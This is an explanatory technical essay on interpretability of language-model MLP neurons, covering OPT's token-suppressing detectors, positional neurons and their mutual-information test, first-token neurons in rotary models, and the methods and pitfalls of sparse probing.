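The two-dimensional model from the first section shows how one neuron can both suppress the token it detects and promote a likely next word. In that model, "sun" has the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "umbrella" has (0, 1). Suppose these are also the tokens' embeddings, as in OPT and GPT-2, which use one matrix for both. When the input is "sun", the stream starts at (1, 0), so "sun" has a logit of 1 and "umbrella" a logit of 0. If nothing changed the stream, the model would predict "sun" again. The neuron computes 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and adds 0.5 × (−2, 4) = (−1, 2), so the stream becomes (0, 2). The logit of "sun" is now 0 and that of "umbrella" is 2. When the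 input is "umbrella", the neuron computes 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and does not activate.

Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes a token's identity from the residual stream. To their knowledge, this was the first example of a mechanism specialised in removing information from the stream. Researchers had tended to assume that the token's identity was gradually obscured by updates that help to predict the next token.

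A simpler explanation for the negative scores is that a word seldom follows itself, so lowering the logit of "weather" right after "weather" improves prediction. Because OPT uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, vocabulary projection can't distinguish between removing the current token and predicting that it won't come next.

The published examples don't settle the matter either, and they don't fully match Voita and colleagues' statement that the most suppressed tokens are exactly those that trigger the neuron. The two most suppressed tokens for the "weather" neuron are "bart" and "antry", word fragments with no obvious connection to weather. The four most suppressed tokens for the "he" detector are all forms of "his", which is not on its list of detected tokens. The current token is not "his" when that neuron fires, so there is no "his" to remove. Suppressing "his" fits the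 prediction explanation, because "his" rarely comes directly after "he" or "him", but it could also be a side effect if the vectors for "he" and "his" are similar.

The 80% figure also needs a baseline. If a detector's output were unrelated to its triggers, it would still point away from them about half the time, or more often if these neurons lower the scores of most tokens. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 80% of 5,351 detectors is about 4,280, far more than half. But ruling out a general tendency to lower scores would require checking how often detectors also point away from tokens that don't trigger them.

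In the 2024 version of their paper, Voita and colleagues write that Gurnee and colleagues' study of GPT-2 validated their findings about suppressed concepts. Gurnee and colleagues did find neurons that lower the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as numbers that could be years. But these neurons are mostly in the last layers, and they fire far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. They lower the score of a plausible next token, while OPT's early detectors suppress a token that the model has already read. The GPT-2 result shows that suppression is common, but it doesn't confirm that neurons in early layers suppress the tokens they detect.

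### What an ablation would have to show

The evidence that OPT's detectors suppress their triggers comes entirely from the model's weights. Voita and colleagues did not ablate the neurons, so their study can't show how much this suppression affects the model's predictions.

A good experiment to find out would remove only the part of a detector's output that points against its triggers, because setting the whole detector to zero would also stop it from promoting likely next words. *Copy Suppression* (2023) used a similar method to study an attention head in GPT-2 that lowers the scores of certain tokens that appeared earlier in the text. To test this explanation of the head, the researchers kept only the negative part of its output along each such token's unembedding vector and measured how much of the head's effect remained.

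Researchers could do the reverse with OPT's detectors, removing the negative part and keeping the rest, and then train a probe to identify the current token from a later layer. If the detectors remove information about the token, the probe should do better without the suppression. If the probe does equally well either way, the token's identity was still there, and the detectors had only moved it out of the direction that makes the model repeat the word. This second result is quite possible, because a vector that promotes "patterns" and "conditions" is itself a sign that the current word is "weather". Separately, if the model gave more probability to repeated words without the suppression, that would show that the suppression helps prediction.

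The experiment would also need a control, such as removing equally large parts of the output in unrelated directions. It should treat all the detectors for a word together, since duplicates could hide the effect of removing just one. Gurnee and colleagues warn in their GPT-2 study that such redundant paths complicate ablation.

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) reports that, even on the tokens where an MLP layer mattered most, the layer made the correct next token only 1.15 times as probable on average, although removing it changed the probabilities of all tokens considerably. An experiment that measured only the correct token's probability could therefore miss a neuron that mainly lowers the probability of wrong ones. The paper also calls one neuron "diagnostic, not causal", and a token detector could similarly be a reliable sign that a word is present but have little influence on what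 the model does next.

A coarser experiment on OPT-66B gives some indication of how much the early layers matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) removed the model's 64 MLP layers one at a time and measured its accuracy on 14 language tasks. With zero or one worked example in the prompt, removing any single layer from 1 to 30 left accuracy about the same or better on the vast majority of tasks. With five examples, some early layers mattered for most tasks.

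The model can therefore often do without any one early layer, including its detectors. But if each layer's neurons detect different words, as Voita and colleagues found, removing a layer would mainly affect text that contains its words, and average accuracy might barely change.

Removing one layer at a time can also hide what several layers do together. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing the first MLP layer reversed the model's preference between the names, while removing any other single MLP layer made little difference. But removing all the other MLP layers at once also reversed the preference.

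*Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports an experiment that ablated individual neurons in Pythia and other models and measured how the model's error on each token changed. A small group of neurons strongly influenced the prediction of rare tokens, with some making those tokens more likely and others less likely. This is causal evidence that single neurons can suppress tokens. However, the researchers chose these neurons by the predictions they affect, not by the tokens that activate them, so the result leaves open whether OPT's detectors suppress their own triggers.

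## Neurons that respond to position in the text

While counting dead neurons in OPT, Voita and colleagues noticed neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text contained. OPT has a learned vector for each of its 2,048 positions and adds it to the token's embedding. The residual stream therefore carries position information from the start, which makes position easy for a neuron to detect.

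### Measuring how much a neuron depends on position

To search for such neurons, Voita and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Here the two quantities are the position of a token and whether the neuron fires on it. They ran Wikipedia articles, maths exercises and program code through the models in texts of exactly T = 2,048 tokens, so that every position was equally common. If f_p is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position p, and f is its overall firing rate, the mutual information is

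I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

Each term in the sum compares the neuron's firing rate at one position with its average rate. If the neuron fires equally often at every position, every term is zero. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if *I* was above 0.05.

Four invented neurons show what this threshold lets through:

| When the neuron fires | Overall rate | I (nats) | Positional? |
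|---|---|---|---|
| Always in half of the positions, never in the others | 50% | 0.693 | Yes |
| Always at the first 20 positions, never later | 0.98% | 0.055 | Yes, just |
| 60% of the time in one half, 40% in the other | 50% | 0.020 | No |
| Always at the first position, never later | 0.05% | 0.004 | No |

For the first neuron, every position contributes log(1/0.5) = log 2, so the average is 0.693, the highest possible score. For the second, each of the first 20 positions contributes log(2,048/20) = 4.63 and each of the other 2,028 contributes about 0.0098, so the average is 0.055. For the third, every position contributes 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 = 0.020.

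These figures use natural logarithms and are in nats. Voita and colleagues don't specify a base, even in the appendix where they derive the formula. With base 2, the results would be 1, 0.079, 0.029 and 0.006, so the same neurons would pass.

The test therefore misses neurons that fire only moderately more often in one part of the text. The third neuron would need firing rates of about 66% and 34% to pass. The test also misses neurons that depend entirely on position but fire at very few positions. With the threshold in nats, a neuron that fires only at the start of a text must fire at 18 or more positions to pass. Some of the neurons that prompted the search may have failed the test.

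A high score doesn't prove that position causes the neuron to fire. Program files often begin with import statements, for example, so a neuron that detects those could fire mostly at low positions. Voita and colleagues guard against this by comparing prose, maths and code. If a neuron always fires in one range of positions and never in another in all three, content is a very unlikely explanation. The comparison is less decisive for neurons that fire some of the time at every position.

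### Four patterns

Voita and colleagues sort positional neurons by how their firing rate changes along the text:

| Type | Firing rate along the text |
|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Rises and falls repeatedly |
| Both extremes | Reaches 0 in some range and 1 in another without oscillating; most often the neuron fires only before or only after a certain position |
| One extreme | Reaches 0 or 1 in some range, but not both |
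| Other | Depends strongly on position but never stays at 0 or 1 |

Each type has a strong and a weak version. For the first three types, the rate in the relevant ranges is exactly 0 or 1 in the strong version and only close to 0 or 1 in the weak version. The last type is strong if the rate at one position predicts the rate at neighbouring positions well, so that the curve is smooth, and weak if the curve is noisy.

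A strong oscillatory neuron fires at some positions and not at others, regardless of the text, and a strong both-extremes neuron comes close to doing the same. A one-extreme neuron might be silent for the first 300 tokens and then fire or not depending on the text, so position determines its behaviour in only part of the range.

### How ten neurons can cover every position

The second layer of the 125M model has ten strong oscillatory neurons. Their firing ranges look similar but are offset from one another in regular steps. Voita and colleagues conclude that the ten neurons efficiently cover all positions and that none is redundant.

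As a smaller, invented example, suppose four neurons follow a cycle of eight positions. A fires at positions 1 to 4, B at 2 to 5, C at 3 to 6 and D at 4 to 7, and the cycle starts again at position 9.

| Position in the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire | A | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D | B, C, D | C, D | D | none |

Any single neuron only narrows the position down to half of the cycle, but each position has its own combination. Every neuron is needed to tell all the positions apart. Without B, for example, positions 1 and 2 would look the same, and so would 5 and 6.

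But position 9 has the same combination as position 1, so the four neurons indicate the place within a cycle but not which cycle it is. Ten neurons arranged like this would distinguish 20 parts of a cycle. Ten on-off neurons can have at most 1,024 combinations under any arrangement, half the number of positions. The smaller OPT models also have many both-extremes neurons, which divide the text into wider ranges, and Voita and colleagues argue that the two types together let the model determine absolute position fairly accurately.

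They base the claim about redundancy on the firing ranges alone and didn't ablate any of the ten neurons. It's also unclear why the model needs these neurons, since the position embeddings are already in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues, who found position neurons in GPT-2 with the same test, point out that the model could have learned embeddings that supply the neurons' output directly.

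The position embeddings may explain the shapes of these patterns. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda et al., 2025) analysed GPT-2's learned position embeddings and found one component that changes linearly with position and another shaped like a sine wave. Together, these components make the first attention layer favour nearby tokens. A ReLU neuron whose input rises steadily with position starts firing at some point and keeps firing, which is a both-extremes pattern. If the input follows a sine wave instead, the neuron fires in regularly spaced ranges of positions, which is an oscillatory pattern. This link is only plausible, because the paper studied attention in GPT-2, not MLP neurons in OPT.

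### Larger models and longer training

Oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type in OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, while the larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, both-extremes neurons also disappear, and one-extreme neurons become more common. Voita and colleagues infer that larger models probably rely on "something more meaningful than absolute position".

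The number of positional neurons rises and falls once in roughly the first third of the network and again in the rest, where the positional patterns are weaker. The n-gram detectors are also in the first third, so Voita and colleagues suggest that the model first uses position locally, to detect short phrases, and later uses it to handle longer contexts. They didn't test this. The 350M model has positional neurons but no dead neurons, so positional neurons can form without whatever makes the other models' early layers sparse.

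To see when the patterns develop, Voita and colleagues trained 125M-parameter models on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data with 3 billion tokens. The models already had very strong positional neurons after 50,000 and 150,000 batches, but oscillatory ones were present only after 300,000. The models apparently learn to tell early positions from late ones first and make finer distinctions much later.

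This result suggests another explanation for the difference between small and large models. The larger models may lack oscillatory neurons because they had too few updates to develop them, rather than because they learned something better than absolute position. The paper that introduced OPT gives batch sizes between 0.5 million and 4 million tokens, generally larger for the larger models. A run of 300 billion tokens takes 600,000 updates with the smallest batches, but only 75,000 with the largest. This explanation is only a possibility, because a 13B model may need a different number of updates than a 125M model. Training one of the larger models for several times as many updates would help to separate the two explanations.

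### Positional neurons without position embeddings

Voita and colleagues also trained a 125M model without position embeddings. After 300,000 batches, it had many strong positional neurons, including both-extremes neurons, but no oscillatory ones.

A model without positional encodings can still represent position because of the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, attention treats the tokens it reads as an unordered set. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) traces this explanation back to work from 2019. Compare the sequences "a b c" and "b a c". At the third position, the first attention layer receives the same set of three tokens in both cases. At the first position, it receives only "a" in one case and only "b" in the other, so its outputs there differ. The second attention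 layer reads those outputs and can therefore tell the sequences apart at the third position, which a model with a single layer can't do.

The mask can also give a neuron a measure of absolute position. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly over all t tokens so far. The marker that opens the text then gets a share of 1/t, which is 1 at the first position, 0.1 at the tenth and 0.01 at the hundredth. A ReLU neuron that takes this share as input, with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.01, fires only at positions 1 to 99, which makes it a both-extremes neuron.

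The model without position embeddings has no oscillatory neurons, possibly because a single threshold on a steadily falling quantity can't produce an oscillating pattern. But in the model with position embeddings, these neurons appeared only between 150,000 and 300,000 training batches, so the other model might need more training.

This experiment shows that neurons in a model without position embeddings respond to position. Voita and colleagues regard it as confirming their earlier hypothesis that such models encode position through positional neurons. But the model may not depend on these neurons, because in the example above, attention had already written the position signal to the residual stream before any neuron read it. Ablating the neurons and testing whether the model still handles word order would address that question.

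### Whether positional neurons fit the key-value account

In Geva and colleagues' key-value account, a neuron's input weights match a pattern in the text and its output weights promote tokens that tend to follow that pattern. Voita and colleagues argue that strong positional neurons do not fit either part of this account, because they fire according to position regardless of the text, and their output weights "do not seem to encode meaningful distributions over vocabulary".

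There is good evidence against the first half of the account, the claim that every key matches a pattern in the text. If a neuron always fires in the same ranges in encyclopedia articles, maths exercises and code, it can't be matching a textual pattern in any ordinary sense. Geva and colleagues' annotators did find a pattern for every neuron in their sample, but they needed only three matching examples out of 25, which a positional neuron could have by chance. The formula behind the account still holds, because a positional neuron's input weights match the part of the residual stream that encodes position.

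The case against the second half is weaker. Voita and colleagues published no vocabulary projections for positional neurons, so readers can't judge how meaningless the distributions are. Projections are also a poor guide to early layers in general. Geva and colleagues' strict test found almost no matches there, even for neurons with recognisable textual patterns. Showing that positional neurons differ from others would require comparing their projections with those of other neurons in the same layer.

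Later attention heads may use the output of the oscillatory neurons to determine which positions to attend to. Researchers could test this by ablating all ten oscillatory neurons in the 125M model together and measuring how attention patterns and prediction errors change at each position.

Positional neurons may also be too rare to matter much to the account as a general description. The 125M model has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, so the ten positional neurons in the second layer make up about 0.3% of that layer. They are exceptions to the account, but it could still describe most other neurons.

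### Models with rotary position embeddings

Most newer models, including the LLaMA and Pythia families, use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) calls the de facto mainstream choice. These models apply position information inside the attention computation at every layer instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream (*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, 2023).

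An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to, and the dot product of the two determines how much attention that token gets. RoPE splits these vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *LeRoPE* (2026) gives the standard rule, in which pair m of a head with d dimensions turns by

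θ_m = b^(−2m/d)

radians per position, where b is typically 10,000. Because only the difference between two angles affects the dot product, the score depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where they stand. At 10 degrees per position, for example, a query at position 7 turns by 70 degrees and a key at position 5 by 50, a difference of 20. At positions 107 and 105, the difference is also 20.

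A neuron in a rotary model can therefore respond to absolute position only if attention layers have first written that information to the residual stream. The causal mask lets them do so, as it does in models without position embeddings. RoPE could also help them do so. When a head attends to the first token of a text, the distance to that token is the current position minus one. If the content of the query and key stays the same, each pair of coordinates adds a wave to the attention score, with periods from about six tokens to tens of thousands. In principle, even oscillatory neurons could therefore develop in a rotary model.

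No published study appears to have searched a rotary (RoPE) model for neurons that respond to ranges of positions, so whether such models have them is an open question. Gurnee and colleagues used a Pythia model for some other measurements, but their account of position neurons concerns GPT-2. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a preliminary investigation of Pythia and calls the analysis of RoPE models "complicated", because the ratio of a head's attention to two tokens may change with position even if the query stays the same. Researchers could still run the mutual-information test on these models, because the test uses only firing rates.

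#### Position in the residual stream

Studies suggest that position information reaches the residual stream, but they don't show that any neuron responds to it. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) isolated the effect of position by using identical content at every position of a model with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), and found that the differences caused by RoPE grew from layer to layer. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) reports that tokens at all positions acquire distinct positional vectors after several layers, and that the first tokens in the text are an important source of this information.

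The results of *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) are compatible with this, though they seem to conflict with it. In a model with absolute position embeddings, removing the position vector from the activations lowered accuracy more than removing random vectors of the same size. In a hybrid model that also used RoPE, this difference disappeared after the second layer. However, the hybrid experiment tested only the position vector added at the start, and a rotary model could build up position information along other directions.

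Work on encoders, which read a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token, is less relevant. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, found that a small encoder with RoPE only weakly represented the large-scale structure of a text. One with learned absolute embeddings did represent it, but lost most of it in the last layer. Encoders have no causal mask, which is one of the clues a language model can use to work out position, so a weak position signal in an encoder with RoPE is little reason to expect a weak one in a language model with RoPE.

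#### Neurons that respond to the first token

The closest neuron-level evidence from rotary models concerns a single position, the first token. In many language models, attention heads direct a large share of their attention to this token, which researchers call an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) points out that this happens even when the first token isn't a special opening marker.

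Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the attention sink to individual neurons. In LLaMA-2 7B, heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no other token to attend to, so it attends to itself, which leaves a distinctive trace in the residual stream. In the MLP layer that follows, the gate term of a single neuron perfectly separates first tokens from all others. One layer later, two neurons respond to the trace and add very large values to the stream at the first position, and later heads then attend to that position.

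Yona and colleagues found one or two such neurons in each of four models (LLaMA-1 7B, LLaMA-2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), always in the second or third layer. Setting these neurons to zero made the unusually large values at the first position much smaller. However, the way the first attention layer marks the token was specific to LLaMA-2.

These neurons aren't purely positional, because they also respond to long runs of one repeated token. If a text consists almost entirely of copies of "the", the heads that attend to different tokens have almost none to attend to, and the later copies come to resemble a first token. This effect appeared after about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1 and 4,000 in Llama 3, but some tokens never produced it in LLaMA-2. In ordinary text, only a token at the start has no different token to attend to, so the neurons look positional.

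The OPT test would miss these neurons even if it were run in full on a rotary model, because a neuron that fires only at the first of 2,048 positions scores 0.004, less than a tenth of the threshold. They are still a better-documented exception to the key-value account than OPT's positional neurons, because the ablations show what they do. Their output changes where later heads attend, which is a different role from promoting likely next tokens.

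## How sparse probing finds the neurons that track a concept

Voita and colleagues could search for token detectors and positional neurons using firing records alone, because the text already shows each token and its position. Searching for neurons that track a concept such as "French" or "athlete" also requires labels. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) labelled tokens or texts for each feature, then trained k-sparse probes on the activations of one MLP layer at a time. These probes are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons, so a probe with k = 1 is just a threshold on a single neuron.

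They probed seven Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons. The labels cover more than 100 features in ten groups:

| Group | Features | Example | Share of positive examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a text | 9 | French | 11% |
| Programming language | 9 | Go | 11% |
| Source of a document | 9 | US patents | 11% |
| Part of speech | 16 | Verb | 20% |
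| Grammatical relation | 29 | Object | 20% |
| Word form | 22 | Past tense | 20% |
| Appearance of a token | 11 | All capitals | 26% |
| Compound words | 21 | "social security" | 20% |
| Parts of a LaTeX document | 14 | Title | 26% |
| Facts about people | 17 | Athlete | 17–50% |

Every feature is a yes-or-no question. A property with several values, like the language of a text, becomes a separate question for each value, such as whether the text is in French.

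### Choosing k neurons out of thousands

Let a_i be the list of activations on example i, and let y_i be 1 if the example has the feature and −1 if it doesn't. The probe has a weight for each neuron, collected in w, and a bias b. It answers yes when w · a_i + b is above zero. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, write the training problem as

minimise Σ_i ℓ(y_i, w · a_i + b) + ‖w‖² / 2γ, with at most k non-zero weights in w.

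The function ℓ penalises wrong or low-confidence predictions. In logistic regression, for example, ℓ(y, u) is log(1 + e^(−yu)). The second term keeps the weights small, and γ sets its strength.

This would be a routine problem without the limit on non-zero weights, but the limit also requires choosing which neurons to use. One MLP layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 neurons, which can form about 134 million pairs and roughly 10²⁹ sets of eight. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

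Scoring each neuron separately avoids searching through combinations of neurons but can miss the best one. Suppose neuron A fires on 80 of 100 French texts, B on 75 of the same 80, and C on the remaining 20, and none fires on texts in other languages. A and B have the best individual scores, but together they cover only 80 of the French texts, while A and C cover all 100.

Most of the selection methods that Gurnee and colleagues compared score each neuron separately. The simplest takes the difference between a neuron's average activation on positive examples and its average on negative ones. Another uses the mutual information between a neuron's activation and the label. This second method can also pick out a neuron whose activation is moderate on French and either very high or very low on everything else, although a linear probe on that neuron alone couldn't use this pattern to identify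 French.

Two other methods train a probe on many neurons at once, so the weight each neuron gets depends on the others. In the first, researchers add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many weights to exactly zero. They then keep the k neurons with the largest weights. In the second, adaptive thresholding, they train a probe, drop the neurons with the smallest weights, retrain on the rest and repeat until k are left. A neuron that looked redundant at first can gain weight when the neurons it overlapped with are dropped.

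Optimal sparse probing looks for the best subset together with a proof that no other subset is better. It uses a cutting-plane solver from Bertsimas and colleagues (Bertsimas also co-wrote the sparse probing study). The solver works as follows:

1. It takes a subset of k neurons and computes the lowest value that the training objective can reach with them.
2. From the same calculation, it gets a slope for every neuron in the layer, which indicates how much including that neuron would help. The problem has a convex form, so extrapolating along these slopes never overestimates the value of another subset. This gives a lower bound for all subsets at once.
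3. It moves to the subset with the lowest bound, computes the true value there and adds the new bounds to the old ones.
4. It stops when no subset has a bound below the best value found.

For example, if the best value so far is 0.30 and the bounds show that no subset without neuron 12 can get below 0.35, the solver can discard all those subsets without trying them.

Whichever method picked the neurons, Gurnee and colleagues then trained a new logistic regression probe on them and tested it on examples it had not seen. The results below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, averaged over models and features with the best layer for each:

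| Selection method | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The difference of means does about as well as far slower methods, especially for a single neuron. The L1 method is the worst of the four at k = 1 and the best at k = 8, probably because it accounts for overlap between neurons. Even eight random neurons score 0.755, so a good score at k = 8 is weak evidence that the model has neurons dedicated to the feature.

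One reason the "optimal" method doesn't win is that its guarantee covers the training objective, not the F1 score on new examples. The method also searched only a small share of the neurons. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first cut each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means, and for optimal probing to 50, or 0.3% of a layer in the largest model. A neuron like C above, which fires on only a fifth of the French texts, could easily fall outside the top 50. The solver also had a 60-second limit, which it often reached at larger k, and if it stops early, it hasn't proved that its answer is the best. The answer may still be the best subset of those 50 neurons, because in one of Bertsimas and colleagues' tests the solver found the best subset early and spent most of its time on the proof.

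These limits come from the number of probes rather than the size of a layer. Bertsimas and colleagues ran the same solver on 14,858 genes from 1,145 lung cancer patients, a problem nearly as wide as Pythia's largest layers. With 50 genes, it distinguished two types of tumour almost as well as an L1 method with 171. But the probing study needed a separate search for each combination of feature, layer and model. Faster solvers would allow a wider search, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys several newer exact methods for such problems.

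### What the negative examples rule out

A probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, which may not be the concept the researcher had in mind. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with politicians. If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and of other people, a neuron that fires on politics in general will score as well as one that fires only on politicians, because the dataset has no political text without a politician's name. If the negative examples are random tokens instead, a neuron that fires on any person's name will score well, since few random tokens are names.

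The remedy is to choose negative examples that differ from the positive ones only in the feature. For verb tense, the researchers used only verbs. For facts about people, they read activations at the surname, because a first name often reveals a person's gender. They also included no name more than three times, so that a few famous people wouldn't dominate.

When a feature belongs to a whole passage, such as its being in French, researchers can't know in advance which tokens to sample, because a neuron for French might fire on every French token or only on some. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged each neuron's activation over the passage. Averaging finds the neuron in either case, but it can make a neuron that fires only on French nouns look like one for French in general. To tell them apart, researchers have to check activations on individual tokens, as the study did for its language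 and code neurons.

The French texts, like those in the other eight languages, came from proceedings of the European Parliament. This usefully keeps the subject matter similar across languages, but it limits the French data to a formal, political style.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

A probe's mistakes are of two kinds, and a separate measure tracks each one. Precision is the share of the probe's yes answers that are correct. Recall is the share of positive examples that it finds. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives,

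precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN).

The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is high only when both are high.

High recall with low precision suggests that a single neuron represents something broader than the label, or that it is polysemantic and also fires on unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron in layer 8 of the 6.9B model when they probed for passive verbs. It fires on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun, like "built" in "the house built in 1900".

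High precision with low recall suggests that a neuron responds to something narrower than the label. For example, probing for verbs turned up a neuron in layer 9 that fires on many verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or on past participles in certain grammatical roles. This pattern is fairly clear, but it doesn't match a category from a grammar book.

Precision also depends on how common the feature is in the dataset. Suppose that a neuron fires on 95% of French tokens and on 1% of all others:

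| Share of French tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 11% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

In the last row, 100 of the 10,000 tokens are French, and the neuron fires on 95 of them. It also fires on 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of its firings are on tokens that aren't French. The neuron behaves the same way in every row. The 11% row matches the study's language dataset, where French is one of nine languages. French may be much rarer in the text that a mostly English model processes.

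The base rate also affects what counts as a bad score. A probe that always predicts yes has an F1 of 0.20 when 11% of the examples are positive and 0.67 when half of them are, so scores for athletes and for French are not directly comparable. Scores are even harder to compare between studies because researchers use different measures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists more than ten in earlier work, including recall, accuracy and correlation.

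A neuron can get a high probing score and still fire mostly on something other than the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for the titles of arXiv papers, they found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its firings over the text. The rest were on section headings. These hardly affected the score because the negative examples were random tokens from outside the titles, and few of those were in headings. Using headings as negative examples would have exposed the problem, but only a researcher who already suspected it would have thought of that. The better safeguard is to look at everything the neuron fires on, including text that the probing dataset leaves out.

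### A good probe with a poor choice of neurons

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object to how earlier studies ranked neurons. These studies trained a probe, used it to rank neurons by importance, and then judged the ranking by how well the same probe performed with the top k neurons. A high score could come from a good ranking or from a probe good enough to perform well despite a bad ranking.

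To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov gave each of two probes its own ranking, the other probe's ranking, a random one and reversed ones. They tested grammatical features such as tense and gender in nine languages, using 768-dimensional word representations from a multilingual BERT. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of these representations, not MLP activations. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, feature and layer, one probe could do better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons.

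Gurnee and colleagues answer that optimal sparse probing proves that it chose the best neurons. That proof covers much less than the whole layer, because the method searches only 50 candidates under a time limit. A stronger answer is that they trained the same kind of probe on every method's selection, so differences between the methods come from the neurons and not from the classifier. The objection matters little at k = 1 anyway, since a researcher can test every neuron in the layer with the same probe.

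For larger k, even the best possible set of k neurons would not include every relevant neuron. If two neurons carry the same information, adding the second does not improve a sparse probe, so it is left out. To find the duplicates, researchers have to remove the selected neurons and run the search again, possibly many times.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible probe can also reach a high score by memorising the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly gave each word one of the 45 possible labels and used the same label wherever the word appeared. Because these labels are random, a language model's representations shouldn't encode them, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

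Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes do about equally well on the real task, but the second can memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. The gap between a probe's two accuracies, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

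A k-sparse probe has far less room to memorise. At k = 1 it has one weight and one bias, which can't store labels for thousands of words. Gurnee and colleagues make this argument, and it is convincing for small k. But choosing the neuron is also part of the fitting. The best of several hundred thousand neurons may match a label because of a quirk of the dataset, which test examples from the same dataset will share. Gurnee and colleagues compared their probes with random neurons and random directions in activation space, but neither comparison measures this effect. Running the same search on randomly labelled words would help measure it.

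*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike natural language. In a control task, "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, whereas in real text it can be either, so the best solution is pure memorisation. A low score on a control task therefore shows that a probe can't memorise words, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

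The advantage of sparse probes shrinks as k grows. Gurnee and colleagues used a collection of true and false sentences to look for a neuron that responds to false statements. Probes with few neurons did badly, and accuracy kept rising until k was about 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect that the probe picked up signs of an unexpected ending, since a false completion is usually also a surprising one, so they don't conclude that the model represents truth across a thousand neurons.

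### Information that the model may not use

As with any probe, a good score doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top coordinates in each ranking and checked whether BERT's output changed in the right way. For tense, a successful change would turn "makes" into "made", not into "make" or "prepared".

Ranking coordinates by the difference of means usually gave the weakest probes of the three methods but was the most effective at changing the model's predictions. The method that was best at picking small sets for a probe was less effective at changing them. The information that a probe can read and the information that the model uses therefore only partly overlap. If this carries over to MLP neurons, filtering by the difference of means may have helped Gurnee and colleagues find neurons that matter to the model.

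Gurnee and colleagues' ablations gave mixed results. Removing a neuron for French made the model worse at predicting French, and the effect was much larger in small models. Removing single neurons that tracked a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, had very little effect when the model was prompted to state these facts. They suggest that the model had computed the fact earlier and the neurons merely responded to it, or that other neurons made up for the loss.

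The type of intervention may be another reason. In one of Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, setting the top 50 coordinates for Spanish gender to zero changed only 1% of predictions and never produced the same word in the other gender. When they shifted those coordinates towards their average values for the other gender, 49% of predictions were wrong, and 37% were the right word in the wrong gender. A value of zero doesn't represent the opposite gender, so a model may have enough information left to get the answer right. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a neuron.

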